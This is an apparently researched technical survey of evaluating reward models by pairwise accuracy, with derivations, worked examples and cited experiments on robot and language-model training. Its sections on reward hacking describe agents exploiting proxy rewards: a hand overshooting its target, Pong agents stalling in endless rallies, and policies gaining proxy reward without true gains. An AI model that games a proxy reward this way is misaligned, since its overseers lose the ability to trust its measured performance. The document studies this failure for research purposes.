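# Evaluating learned reward models by how accurately they rank preference pairs

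## How reward models learn from pairs and are scored on them

A reward model is a learned function that scores a single step or a whole piece of behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour. Researchers train reward models for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, when nobody can write down the right reward by hand. The training data are usually judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The most common test of a trained model uses the same kind of judgements, on pairs held out from training. It measures the model's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the better behaviour the higher score.

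A high score matters only if an agent trained with the reward model behaves well. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from simulated robots, where the researcher knows the true reward and can hide it from the model.

### One robot task

The walker is a two-legged figure in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues trained it to stand, walk and run. At each time step, the simulator outputs a state (joint angles, speeds and the height of the torso), and the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, uses that state to choose a torque for each joint. Because torques are real numbers, this is a continuous control task. Each trial lasts 1,000 steps. Its full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short clip cut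 from it is a segment. The simulator also has a ground-truth reward, a formula that gives the walker points at each step for holding its torso up and, in the walking task, for moving forward fast enough. The sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment is its return.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern method of learning a reward function from human comparisons. Its opening examples are cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which are harder to express as a formula than walking. A person could demonstrate some such tasks, but hardly with a body that has many joints and a nonhuman shape. Scoring the agent's behaviour directly would take people too long, because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead had people compare short clips of the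 agent's behaviour, fitted a reward function to the comparisons, and trained the agent on that function. People then had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Earlier researchers had also learned from comparisons, but mostly on small problems or with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks and to bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom.

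Reward models are trained on comparisons rather than numerical scores for two reasons. The first is that people are more consistent when comparing. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially in continuous control. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, give a psychological explanation, which is that a scorer has to hold an absolute scale in working memory, and the scale drifts. The second reason applies even when the scores contain no human error. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with the exact true return of each clip, the continuous-control results got much worse, probably because rewards vary so widely in size that predicting them is harder than predicting which of two is larger.

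### From a comparison to a reward

A comparison names a winner, and training needs a number for every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, bridges the gap. Write R(A) for the return that the learned reward function gives to segment A. The model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

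Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 5 gives 0.993. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win in the same way. Some versions, including that of Bewley and colleagues, divide the difference in returns by a temperature, which sets how large a lead must be before the choice becomes predictable.

Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices likely. For each pair the label is a pair of weights, μ(A) and μ(B): 1 and 0 if the person chose A, 0 and 1 if B, and one half each for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for the pair is

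loss = −μ(A) log P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) log P(B preferred to A),

and training minimises its sum over all pairs. When A is the winner, each training step pushes up the reward of every moment in A and pushes down that of every moment in B, with a force proportional to 1 − P(A preferred to B). Pairs that the model already predicts with confidence therefore change it little. The label does not single out the moment that made the difference, so the model has to narrow that down from the overlap between many pairs.

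Only differences in return enter the formula, so preferences identify rewards only through those differences, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) states. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no prediction when the segments have equal length. If the lengths differ, the longer segment gains more, so *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, compares only segments of equal length. Because the data do not determine the zero point, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

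The formula also underestimates labellers' errors. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in return grows, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. Even so, plain Bradley-Terry remains the de facto standard (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, *ResponseRank*, 2025).

### The training loop

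The schedule that Metcalf and colleagues used for the walker shows how reward learning and policy training alternate. The robot first moves at random for 1,000 steps, then explores without a task for 9,000 more to produce varied behaviour. A program cuts segments from this experience, pairs them, and selects pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. A crowd of people or a simulated teacher that uses the ground-truth reward labels each pair as a win for one side or a tie. People can also answer that they cannot tell, and pairs on which most of them do so are discarded. The reward model trains on all labels so far, and the policy then trains on the updated reward model for 20,000 steps, which produces new behaviour for the next round. Ten rounds of 100 pairs make 1,000 labels, and the policy continues training to step 500,000.

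Using 700 human labels per task, Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of training on the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Hired labellers compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. For the same number of labels, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips.

In online collection, labels keep arriving while the policy changes. In a fixed, or offline, dataset, all the pairs come from one source of behaviour and are collected before any policy trains on the reward model. Some designs fall in between. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) saved 500 trajectories at even intervals over a million steps of training on the true signal, drew 100,000 comparisons from them, fitted three models by the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, and only then trained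 a new agent on the result. The data were fixed, but they covered an agent's behaviour as it went from clumsy to skilled.

When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs gathered at the start of training, the agent performed poorly. They explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, while the reward model has captured only the part of the true reward that mattered early. In the video game Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A held-out test set has the same weakness as an early batch of labels, because it covers only the behaviours that existed when it was collected.

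### Pairwise accuracy, exactly

Take N test pairs, each with a preferred member and another member. Then

accuracy = (number of pairs with R(preferred) > R(other)) / N.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark for language reward models, uses this strict inequality in its formula. Bewley and colleagues do the equivalent by counting any pair with a predicted probability of 0.5 or less as an error. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5 on average, and a score well below that suggests the model has learned the ordering backwards.

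Ties can come from the labeller or from the model. If the labeller called the pair a tie, neither member is preferred, so the formula does not apply and the pair has to be left out of the count. If the model gives both members the same return, the strict rule counts that as an error. A model that gives everything the same score then gets 0, although its scores are exactly as uninformative as coin flips. Counting each such tie as half a success would give it 0.5. The choice of rule hardly matters for a network that outputs arbitrary real numbers, but it can matter a good deal for a model such as RoboReward, a robot reward model that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5.

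A model can score above 0.5 without having learned the task, because any cue that correlates with the label will raise its score. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which presents a reward model for many kinds of robot, guards against one such cue by cutting every video to eight frames, because the model could otherwise use a trajectory's length as a stand-in for its quality.

Researchers usually split their data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set, and the validation set guides decisions such as when to stop training. Those decisions fit the model partly to the validation set, so researchers take the final figure from a test set that played no part in them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) stopped training once the validation loss had not fallen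 for ten passes through the data. On Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm must touch a target, their model correctly ordered 95.4% of training pairs, 95.6% of validation pairs and 96.6% of test pairs. Accuracies this close rule out overfitting, meaning success on the training pairs that does not carry over to new pairs from the same source.

### Splitting by trajectory

That conclusion holds only because Tien and colleagues drew the test pairs from a separate set of trajectories. N trajectories yield N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a few trajectories make a large dataset. Their 52,326 training pairs came from just 324 trajectories, each of which appears in 323 pairs. If they had instead shuffled these pairs and held out a tenth for testing, each trajectory in the test pairs would still have appeared in about 290 training pairs. A lookup table with one number for each of the 324 trajectories could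 then rank the test pairs almost perfectly, yet it would be useless for any new behaviour. The training pairs would often imply the answer to a test pair, since if A beat B and B beat C in training, A should beat C in the test.

Splitting the trajectories before forming pairs within each part keeps any trajectory from appearing in both training and test pairs. Tien and colleagues built their 1,770 test pairs from 60 trajectories kept separate from the training set. This left unused the 19,440 possible pairs that combine a training trajectory with a test trajectory. Segments also have to be split by whole trajectory, because two segments from the same trajectory can share most of their frames.

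Biologists who predict interactions between pairs of genes or proteins have run into the same problem. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses Park and Marcotte's scheme, which sorts test pairs by whether both, one or neither of the proteins also appears in the training pairs. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* reports that models look significantly better in validation when the members of the test pairs also appear in the training pairs.

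Repeated pairs are another problem. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) converted experts' rankings of small groups of car-racing trajectories into pairs. Some trajectories appeared in several groups, so the same pair could occur more than once, and only one copy of each was kept.

Shared trajectories also make a test set effectively smaller than its number of pairs. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference predictor for robot arms on 433 pairs built from 139 trajectories. On one task, 4 successful and 31 failed runs gave 124 pairs, and the model ranked 96.0% of them correctly. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. But one unusual successful run affects 31 pairs, so Nie and colleagues resampled whole trajectories and got an interval of 87.9% to 100%. On another task, with two successes and five failures,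 the interval was 20% to 100%.

### A worked example

Four trajectories A, B, C and D have true returns of 10, 7, 4 and 1. A reward model gives them 8, 9, 3 and 2.

| Pair | True returns | Learned returns | In order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 10, 7 | 8, 9 | no |
| A, C | 10, 4 | 8, 3 | yes |
| A, D | 10, 1 | 8, 2 | yes |
| B, C | 7, 4 | 9, 3 | yes |
| B, D | 7, 1 | 9, 2 | yes |
| C, D | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | yes |

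Five of six pairs are in order, so the accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. Many papers report Kendall's tau instead, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. It is the number of pairs in order minus the number out of order, divided by the number of pairs: (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, every pair that is not in order is out of order. If the accuracy over all pairs is a, the share out of order is 1 − a, and

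tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

The two measures then give the same information on different scales. Liang and colleagues report a tau of 0.64 for their own model and 0.50 for the smaller version of RoboReward. Without ties, these would correspond to accuracies of 0.82 and 0.75. If the learned returns contain ties, this conversion still holds when accuracy counts each tie as half a success, but not when it counts ties as errors.

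Neither measure depends on the size of the gap between two returns. Multiplying the learned returns by ten, to 80, 90, 30 and 20, leaves accuracy at 0.83 but raises the average cross-entropy loss from 0.27 to 1.67, because the model now gives almost all the probability to the wrong option in the one pair it misranks. Kaufmann and colleagues point out more generally that accuracy captures the order of preferences but not their strength, and they propose measuring strength separately, by the correlation between true and predicted gaps.

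Pairwise accuracy also ignores where in the ranking an error occurs. A model that gave 9, 8, 2 and 3 would also score 0.83, but it would misorder only the two worst trajectories and still pick out the best. Zhou and Li report a stricter measure that distinguishes these cases, the share of sets of four in which the right answer ranks first. The best of their 24 language reward models reached 70% on pairs, and the best result on sets of four was 49%, where guessing gives 25%.

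### The other test: train a policy

Reward models are used to train policies, so the direct test of one is to train a policy on it and measure that policy's return under the ground-truth reward. *B-Pref* divides this return by that of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, so a score of 1 means the reward model was as useful as the ground-truth reward. For tasks with a clear goal, such as pressing a button, it uses the success rate. Bewley and colleagues instead measure how far the policy's return falls below that of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, as a fraction of the gap between the latter's return and a random policy's.

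Measuring a reward model's accuracy takes far less computation and time than training a policy on it. Accuracy takes one pass of the model over a stored set of trajectories, and the same set can be reused for every later model. Tien and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps and repeated this three times. Nie and colleagues used 1.2 million steps per run, with five runs on each of four tasks, or 24 million steps for a single reward model. On a real robot, a run by Liang and colleagues took up to 45 minutes, with a person present to reset the scene. Labels also cost money. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in human time, compared with about $25 in computing for one training run on an Atari game.

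Another drawback of policy training is that it tests the learning algorithm along with the reward. On HalfCheetah, a running task, one of Tien and colleagues' reward models ordered 99.7% of validation pairs correctly, yet the policy trained on it reached a true return of only 1,237, against 3,447 for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the better policy far higher, 816 to 191, so it ranked the two correctly and the failure was in the search for a good policy. The test also needs a ground-truth reward or at least a clear criterion of success. Christiano and colleagues had neither for the backflips they taught a one-legged robot, so they could only show videos.

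Measuring accuracy avoids all of this, but it doesn't show what an agent does with the reward. On two of three simulated aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that their tree-shaped reward models predicted preferences more accurately than neural networks did, but the policies trained on the tree models were no better than those trained on the networks.

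## What mathematics says a ranking score can guarantee

Pairwise accuracy can fail to predict policy performance in both directions. Simple algebra is enough to construct reward functions that misorder segments but still lead to the best policy, and others that order every trajectory correctly but lead to the wrong one.

### The right policy from the wrong order

Accuracy does not depend on the scale of the rewards, and it should not, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the order of any two policies unchanged.

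Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, also leaves the best policies unchanged, but accuracy does not ignore it. Shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward r for a step from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If Φ is the height of the walker's torso, the agent earns a bonus for getting up and pays it back when it falls. Over a run of n steps, from state s₀ to state sₙ, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave

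shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the term with Φ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. The returns of runs from the same start then all change by the same amount, so the runs keep their order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove this for trajectory distributions, meaning the mix of runs that chance can produce. They needed this result for their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a ranking measure based on Kendall's tau. They also prove that shaping can reverse the order of two distributions that start differently, so the common start is essential.

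Segments are short and start in different states, so this result does not apply to them. With γ at 0.99, the factor γⁿ is about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but still 0.6 after 50. Ignoring discounting, suppose segment A has a return of 5 and segment B a return of 4. The walker sinks during A, so its potential falls by 2, and gets up during B, so its potential rises by 1. Shaping adds these changes to the returns, which become 3 for A and 5 for B, reversing their order. A model that had learned the shaped reward perfectly would get this pair wrong, so a low score on segments does not prove that a reward model is bad.

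Such flips are hard to avoid. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies which changes to a reward preserve the order of all possible segments. These changes must keep single-step rewards in the same order and leave rewards of zero at zero, except on steps that can never happen. Shaping generally does neither. The result is about preserving order across segments of every length, down to a single step, so a test set whose segments all have the same length is less demanding.

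### The wrong policy from the right order

Muslimani and colleagues use a driving task with three possible trajectories. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. If the true return of a crash is −200, the same policy has an expected return of −11, and staying parked is better. Both reward functions rank the three trajectories identically, so a model with the first would score 1.0 on test pairs labelled by the second, yet it would rate a policy that crashes 10% of the time above staying parked.

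Skalse and colleagues conclude that knowing the order of individual outcomes is not enough to rank policies whose outcomes depend on chance. Those policies are ranked by expected return, which also depends on how far apart the outcomes' returns are. They prove that preferences between all gambles over outcomes determine the reward up to positive rescaling, potential-based shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and changes to steps that the agent can never reach.

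Noisy labels can contain more information than perfect ones. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share who choose A over B reveals how much better A is, whereas a labeller who never errs reveals only that A is better. This depends on unlimited data and on exactly that kind of noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, under other assumptions, even an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences based on the summed reward of segments is not guaranteed to identify the best policies. Even when the labels do reveal how much better A is, pairwise accuracy does not measure whether a model has learned this.

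### Where the errors fall

Even without chance, how much an error matters depends on its place in the ranking. In the earlier example with four trajectories, an optimiser that picks the trajectory with the highest learned return loses 3 points if the model swaps the best two and nothing if it swaps the worst two, although the model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

The contrast grows with the number of behaviours. If a reward model ranks 100 behaviours correctly except that it puts the worst one first, it misorders 99 of the 4,950 pairs. Its accuracy is 0.98, yet the optimiser picks the worst behaviour. If the model instead puts the best behaviour first and reverses the order of the other 99, its accuracy is only 0.02, but the optimiser picks the best behaviour. With n behaviours, the two accuracies are 1 − 2/n and 2/n.

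Real training changes a policy gradually instead of moving it straight to the top-ranked output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, a family of methods that make this change by shifting the policy's probability towards behaviour with higher reward. In the paper's simplified setting, an output generally gains probability only if its reward is above the policy's current average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely produces it. Misordering two outputs whose rewards are both below that average therefore does little harm.

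Some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the policy started out much more likely to produce the mediocre output, it stalled there. Erroneously giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 as well led the policy directly to the best one.

Shang and colleagues then built a version of accuracy that does not penalize errors among outputs with below-average reward. They compared it with plain accuracy by training each of four language models with 13 reward models. The new version usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4, so where errors occur explains only part of the gap between accuracy and performance.

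### A 90% accurate model with a runaway optimum

The most serious errors may lie outside the test set. Suppose a robot hand slides along a rail towards a target, and d is its remaining distance, positive before the target and negative beyond it. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the target. The learned reward is −d, which equals the true reward before the target but keeps rising beyond it. The hand is short of the target in 90% of the test behaviours, and its distance from the target has the same distribution on both sides.

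| Pair | Share of pairs | Share ranked correctly | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short of the target | 0.81 | all | 0.81 |
| One on each side | 0.18 | half | 0.09 |
| Both beyond the target | 0.01 | none | 0 |

In the mixed pairs, the learned reward is always higher for the hand that has passed the target, but that hand is closer to the target in only half of these pairs. Overall accuracy is 0.90. An agent trained on this reward moves to the target, passes it and keeps going, because the learned reward has no maximum. Its true reward rises at first and then falls without limit.

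If a share p of the test behaviours is short of the target, accuracy is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. Collecting more early, clumsy behaviour could raise accuracy to 0.99 without changing the reward model, but accuracy would still be 0 on pairs that the trained agent produces beyond the target.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They define a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. They observed it in simulated traffic control, pandemic response and blood-glucose regulation. In the traffic task, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. They note that an earlier attempt to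 define a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation admitted only rescaled copies of the true reward.

Their definition also leads to a positive guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the resulting training method, in which the agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for this divergence. The penalty is weaker when r is high. If the distances in the rail example are spread evenly from 0 to 1 metre, r is about 0.55, so the learned reward qualifies as a proxy. But if the new policy reaches states that the base policy never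 visits, such as those where the hand is more than a metre past the target, χ² becomes infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

### The ceiling that noisy labels set

So far the test labels have been correct. Human labels are not, and their errors limit the score that any model can expect. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, half the test pairs have a true return gap of 0.5, and the other half have a gap of 2. The label agrees with the true order with probability

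1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.62 for the close pairs, and 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 for the others.

The average is 0.75, so even a perfect model, one identical to the true reward function, would score about 0.75 on this test. No model can have a higher expected score, because the true order is the more likely label in every pair.

The ceiling depends on the pairs and the labellers. If more consistent labellers doubled the effective gaps to 1 and 4, the ceiling would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. Taking a majority vote of three independent labels per pair would instead raise it to 0.82. A simulated teacher that makes no mistakes has a ceiling of 1. Choosing pairs that are hard to tell apart lowers the ceiling. Scores from two datasets are therefore comparable only if their ceilings are similar.

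Noise also changes how much each error lowers the score. Misordering a pair changes the chance of agreement from p to 1 − p, which is a drop of 0.24 for a close pair and 0.76 for a wide one. If two models each misorder a fifth of all pairs, the one whose errors are all in close pairs has an expected score of 0.70, and the one whose errors are all in wide pairs has one of 0.60. With perfect labels, both would score 0.80. Noisy labels lower the score, but they make it somewhat sensitive to the size of the gaps.

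### Bounds on regret

Regret is the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best possible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) measures a reward model's error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the data, which is stricter than the share of misordered pairs. It proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every state and action. But it also proves that for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. It finds similar problems when training keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

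The average error can be small even when the error on a rare step is large. A step that makes up one millionth of the data can have a reward that is 1,000 too high and add only 0.001 to the average error. An optimiser that finds this step will repeat it as often as it can.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a bound that shows how much coverage matters. Their setting is a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward, with no later consequences. They assume a finite set of actions and a model class that can represent the true reward up to a term that depends only on the situation. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward after subtracting its average in each situation, so that only differences between actions count. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest learned reward,

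regret ≤ 2e√(C − 1).

The coverage coefficient C depends on q, the probability that the data-collecting policy takes an action in a given situation. C is the largest 1/q among the actions that some model in the class would rank first, averaged over situations. If each of these actions has a probability of at least 1%, C is at most 100 and regret is at most about 20e. Guaranteeing regret below 0.1 then requires an error e of at most about 0.005. If the policy never takes one of these actions, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

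Lee and colleagues also analyse a more cautious policy, which subtracts a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. Its regret bound has the same form, but C now depends only on how often the data contain the best action. If the best action appears half the time in every situation, C is 2 and regret is at most 2e. However, setting the penalty requires knowing both the data-collecting policy and a bound on e.

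Pairwise accuracy cannot replace e in these formulas. A model can order every pair correctly and still get the sizes of the differences wrong, as in the driving example, so an accuracy of 1.0 puts no limit on e.

### Perfectly accurate and slow to teach

Regret bounds assume that the agent finds the best policy for the learned reward. In practice, training time is limited, and how fast the agent learns depends partly on the size of the gaps between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow.

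The key quantity is reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the outputs that the current policy produces. It equals half the average squared difference in reward between two independently sampled outputs, so it is low when the reward model gives similar rewards to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. For language models trained by policy gradient, the first theorem of Razin and colleagues gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a given amount. This minimum scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long.

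In a small example, a policy has one adjustable score for each of four behaviours and chooses among them with equal probability. Exact policy gradient raises a behaviour's score at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. One reward model ranks the behaviours correctly, with rewards of 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0. The best behaviour's score then rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.0015 = 0.000375. Another model gives 1 to the best behaviour and 0 to the other three. It orders only three of the six pairs, for an accuracy of 0.5, but the best behaviour's score rises at a rate of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, 500 times as fast.

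More generally, the second theorem shows that for any starting policy with one adjustable score per output, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because a model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's likely outputs but not to another's.

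Multiplying the first model's rewards by 1,000 would fix the problem, which is why Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale in their experiments. Rescaling helps less when a model gives very different rewards to outputs that are unlikely under the policy but nearly equal rewards to likely ones. The overall spread then looks normal, but the policy rarely produces the outputs that account for it.

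To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's outputs and the dataset's outputs. A sixth reward model ranked outputs in the same order as the ground truth but with smaller differences between their rewards.

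| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Ground-truth order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

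Training on the perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the ground truth did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation should not be taken as a general finding.

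Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several language models, the best reward model depended on the language model. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance every time. It produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these did not carry over to the true reward.

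It is less clear how far this applies to robots. The proofs concern policies that choose from a finite set of outputs, but a robot's torques are real numbers. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled their learned rewards to a constant spread, which removes the simplest form of the problem. The size of the reward gaps does not matter for methods that only pick the best of several finished samples, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for these methods.

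### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these results show that a bad case exists, not that it is typical. Razin and colleagues stress that their second theorem does not imply that accurate reward models tend to work poorly for training, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models work well and others do not. The negative result of Fluri and colleagues likewise does not establish how often ordinary training produces a model with a large error on rare inputs. The positive bounds have to hold in the worst case, so typical regret may be far below them.

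Experiments are needed to estimate how often optimising a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and paired each true reward with proxies at varying distances from it. As they optimised the proxies more strongly, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they made the proxies, which was by blending the true reward with a second random one. A neural network trained on preferences makes a different kind of error, concentrated where it has little data, so optimising its reward may cause this failure more or less often.

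## Experiments comparing ways to generate the behaviours

A reward model is least reliable on kinds of behaviour that are scarce in its training data, and which kinds are scarce depends on how researchers generated the behaviours. In online collection, the behaviours come from the agent as it trains. A fixed dataset needs another source, which has to supply behaviours ranging from clumsy to skilled, because a model learns little from pairs in which both runs are equally good.

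Some of these sources also label the pairs without using a person or a true reward, so the labels may be wrong. Even if the labels are correct, the pairs may leave out behaviour that a policy trained on the reward model later shows. For example, clips of a robot falling over don't show how it should run.

### Snapshots of a learning agent

An agent produces behaviour of varying quality as it learns. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this in a method called T-REX. They trained agents on the true reward in three tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Training lasted 500 updates, and they saved the policy after every fifth. They then ran each saved policy for 1,000 steps, which gave 100 trajectories per task, and ranked these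 by true return.

To test whether a reward model could judge behaviour that was better than any it had seen, the researchers kept only the worst trajectories: 9, 12 or 24 for HalfCheetah, 9, 12 or 18 for Hopper, and 12 or 40 for Ant. Nine trajectories make only 36 pairs, so they sampled 5,000 random pairs of 50-step segments from the trajectories. They labelled the segment from the higher-ranked trajectory as better even if it showed a stumble, so some labels were wrong although the trajectories were ranked correctly. In Atari games, they reduced such errors by never taking the better game's segment from an earlier point than the worse game's segment, since a late segment from a poor game can look better than an early one from a good game.

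Brown and colleagues tested the method's tolerance for wrong labels on Hopper by randomly swapping neighbouring trajectories in the ranking. They repeated the experiment nine times at each noise level. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the trajectory pairs were in the wrong order.

They also ranked the trajectories by time instead of by true return, assuming that a later snapshot is better than an earlier one. At most levels of demonstration quality, the resulting policies were about as good as those from the true ranking, so time order was evidently accurate enough on these tasks. The time ranking still depended indirectly on the true reward, because that reward was what made the agent improve.

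In *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) get the improvement from imitation instead. In adversarial imitation learning, a network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a demonstrator's, and the agent learns to behave so that the network cannot distinguish them. The two train in turn, and the agent's behaviour gradually comes to resemble the demonstrator's. The method, APEC, pairs policies from widely separated iterations of this process and treats the later policy as the better one. Iterations 10 and 200 would make a more suitable pair than 190 and 200, whose policies might differ only by chance.

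Zhang and colleagues prove the assumption that, in each selected pair, the later policy performs better on average than the earlier one. A run of the later policy can still be worse than a run of the earlier one, so a dataset built from single runs can contain wrong labels even when the proof applies.

### Noise added to a finished policy

Adding increasing amounts of noise to a policy can also produce behaviours of graded quality. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, start from unranked demonstrations. For each robot task, they used a single 1,000-step trajectory from a partly trained agent, which stood in for a mediocre human demonstrator. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator by training a network to predict its action from the state. It then runs the clone with noise, replacing the clone's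 action with a random one with probability ε at each step.

The robot tasks used 20 noise levels ε from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each, giving 100 trajectories. The run with less noise counts as the better one, so the pairs can be labelled without a person or the true reward. Brown and colleagues discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which left 2,625 of the 4,750 pairs from different levels. They cut clips of at most 50 steps from these and trained three networks, each on a different set of 5,000 clip pairs. They used the average of the three networks' outputs as the reward.

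Tien and colleagues kept the noise, but used an expert instead of the clone and true labels instead of automatic ones.

1. Train an expert policy on the task's ground-truth reward.
2. Run it with a random action at each step with probability 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. At 0 the behaviour is the expert's, and at 1 it is entirely random.
3. Collect 40, 120 or 324 trajectories in this way for the small, medium or large dataset.
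4. Form every possible pair, which gives 780, 7,140 or 52,326 pairs.
5. Label each pair by the ground-truth returns of its two trajectories.
6. Generate separate trajectories for validation and testing.

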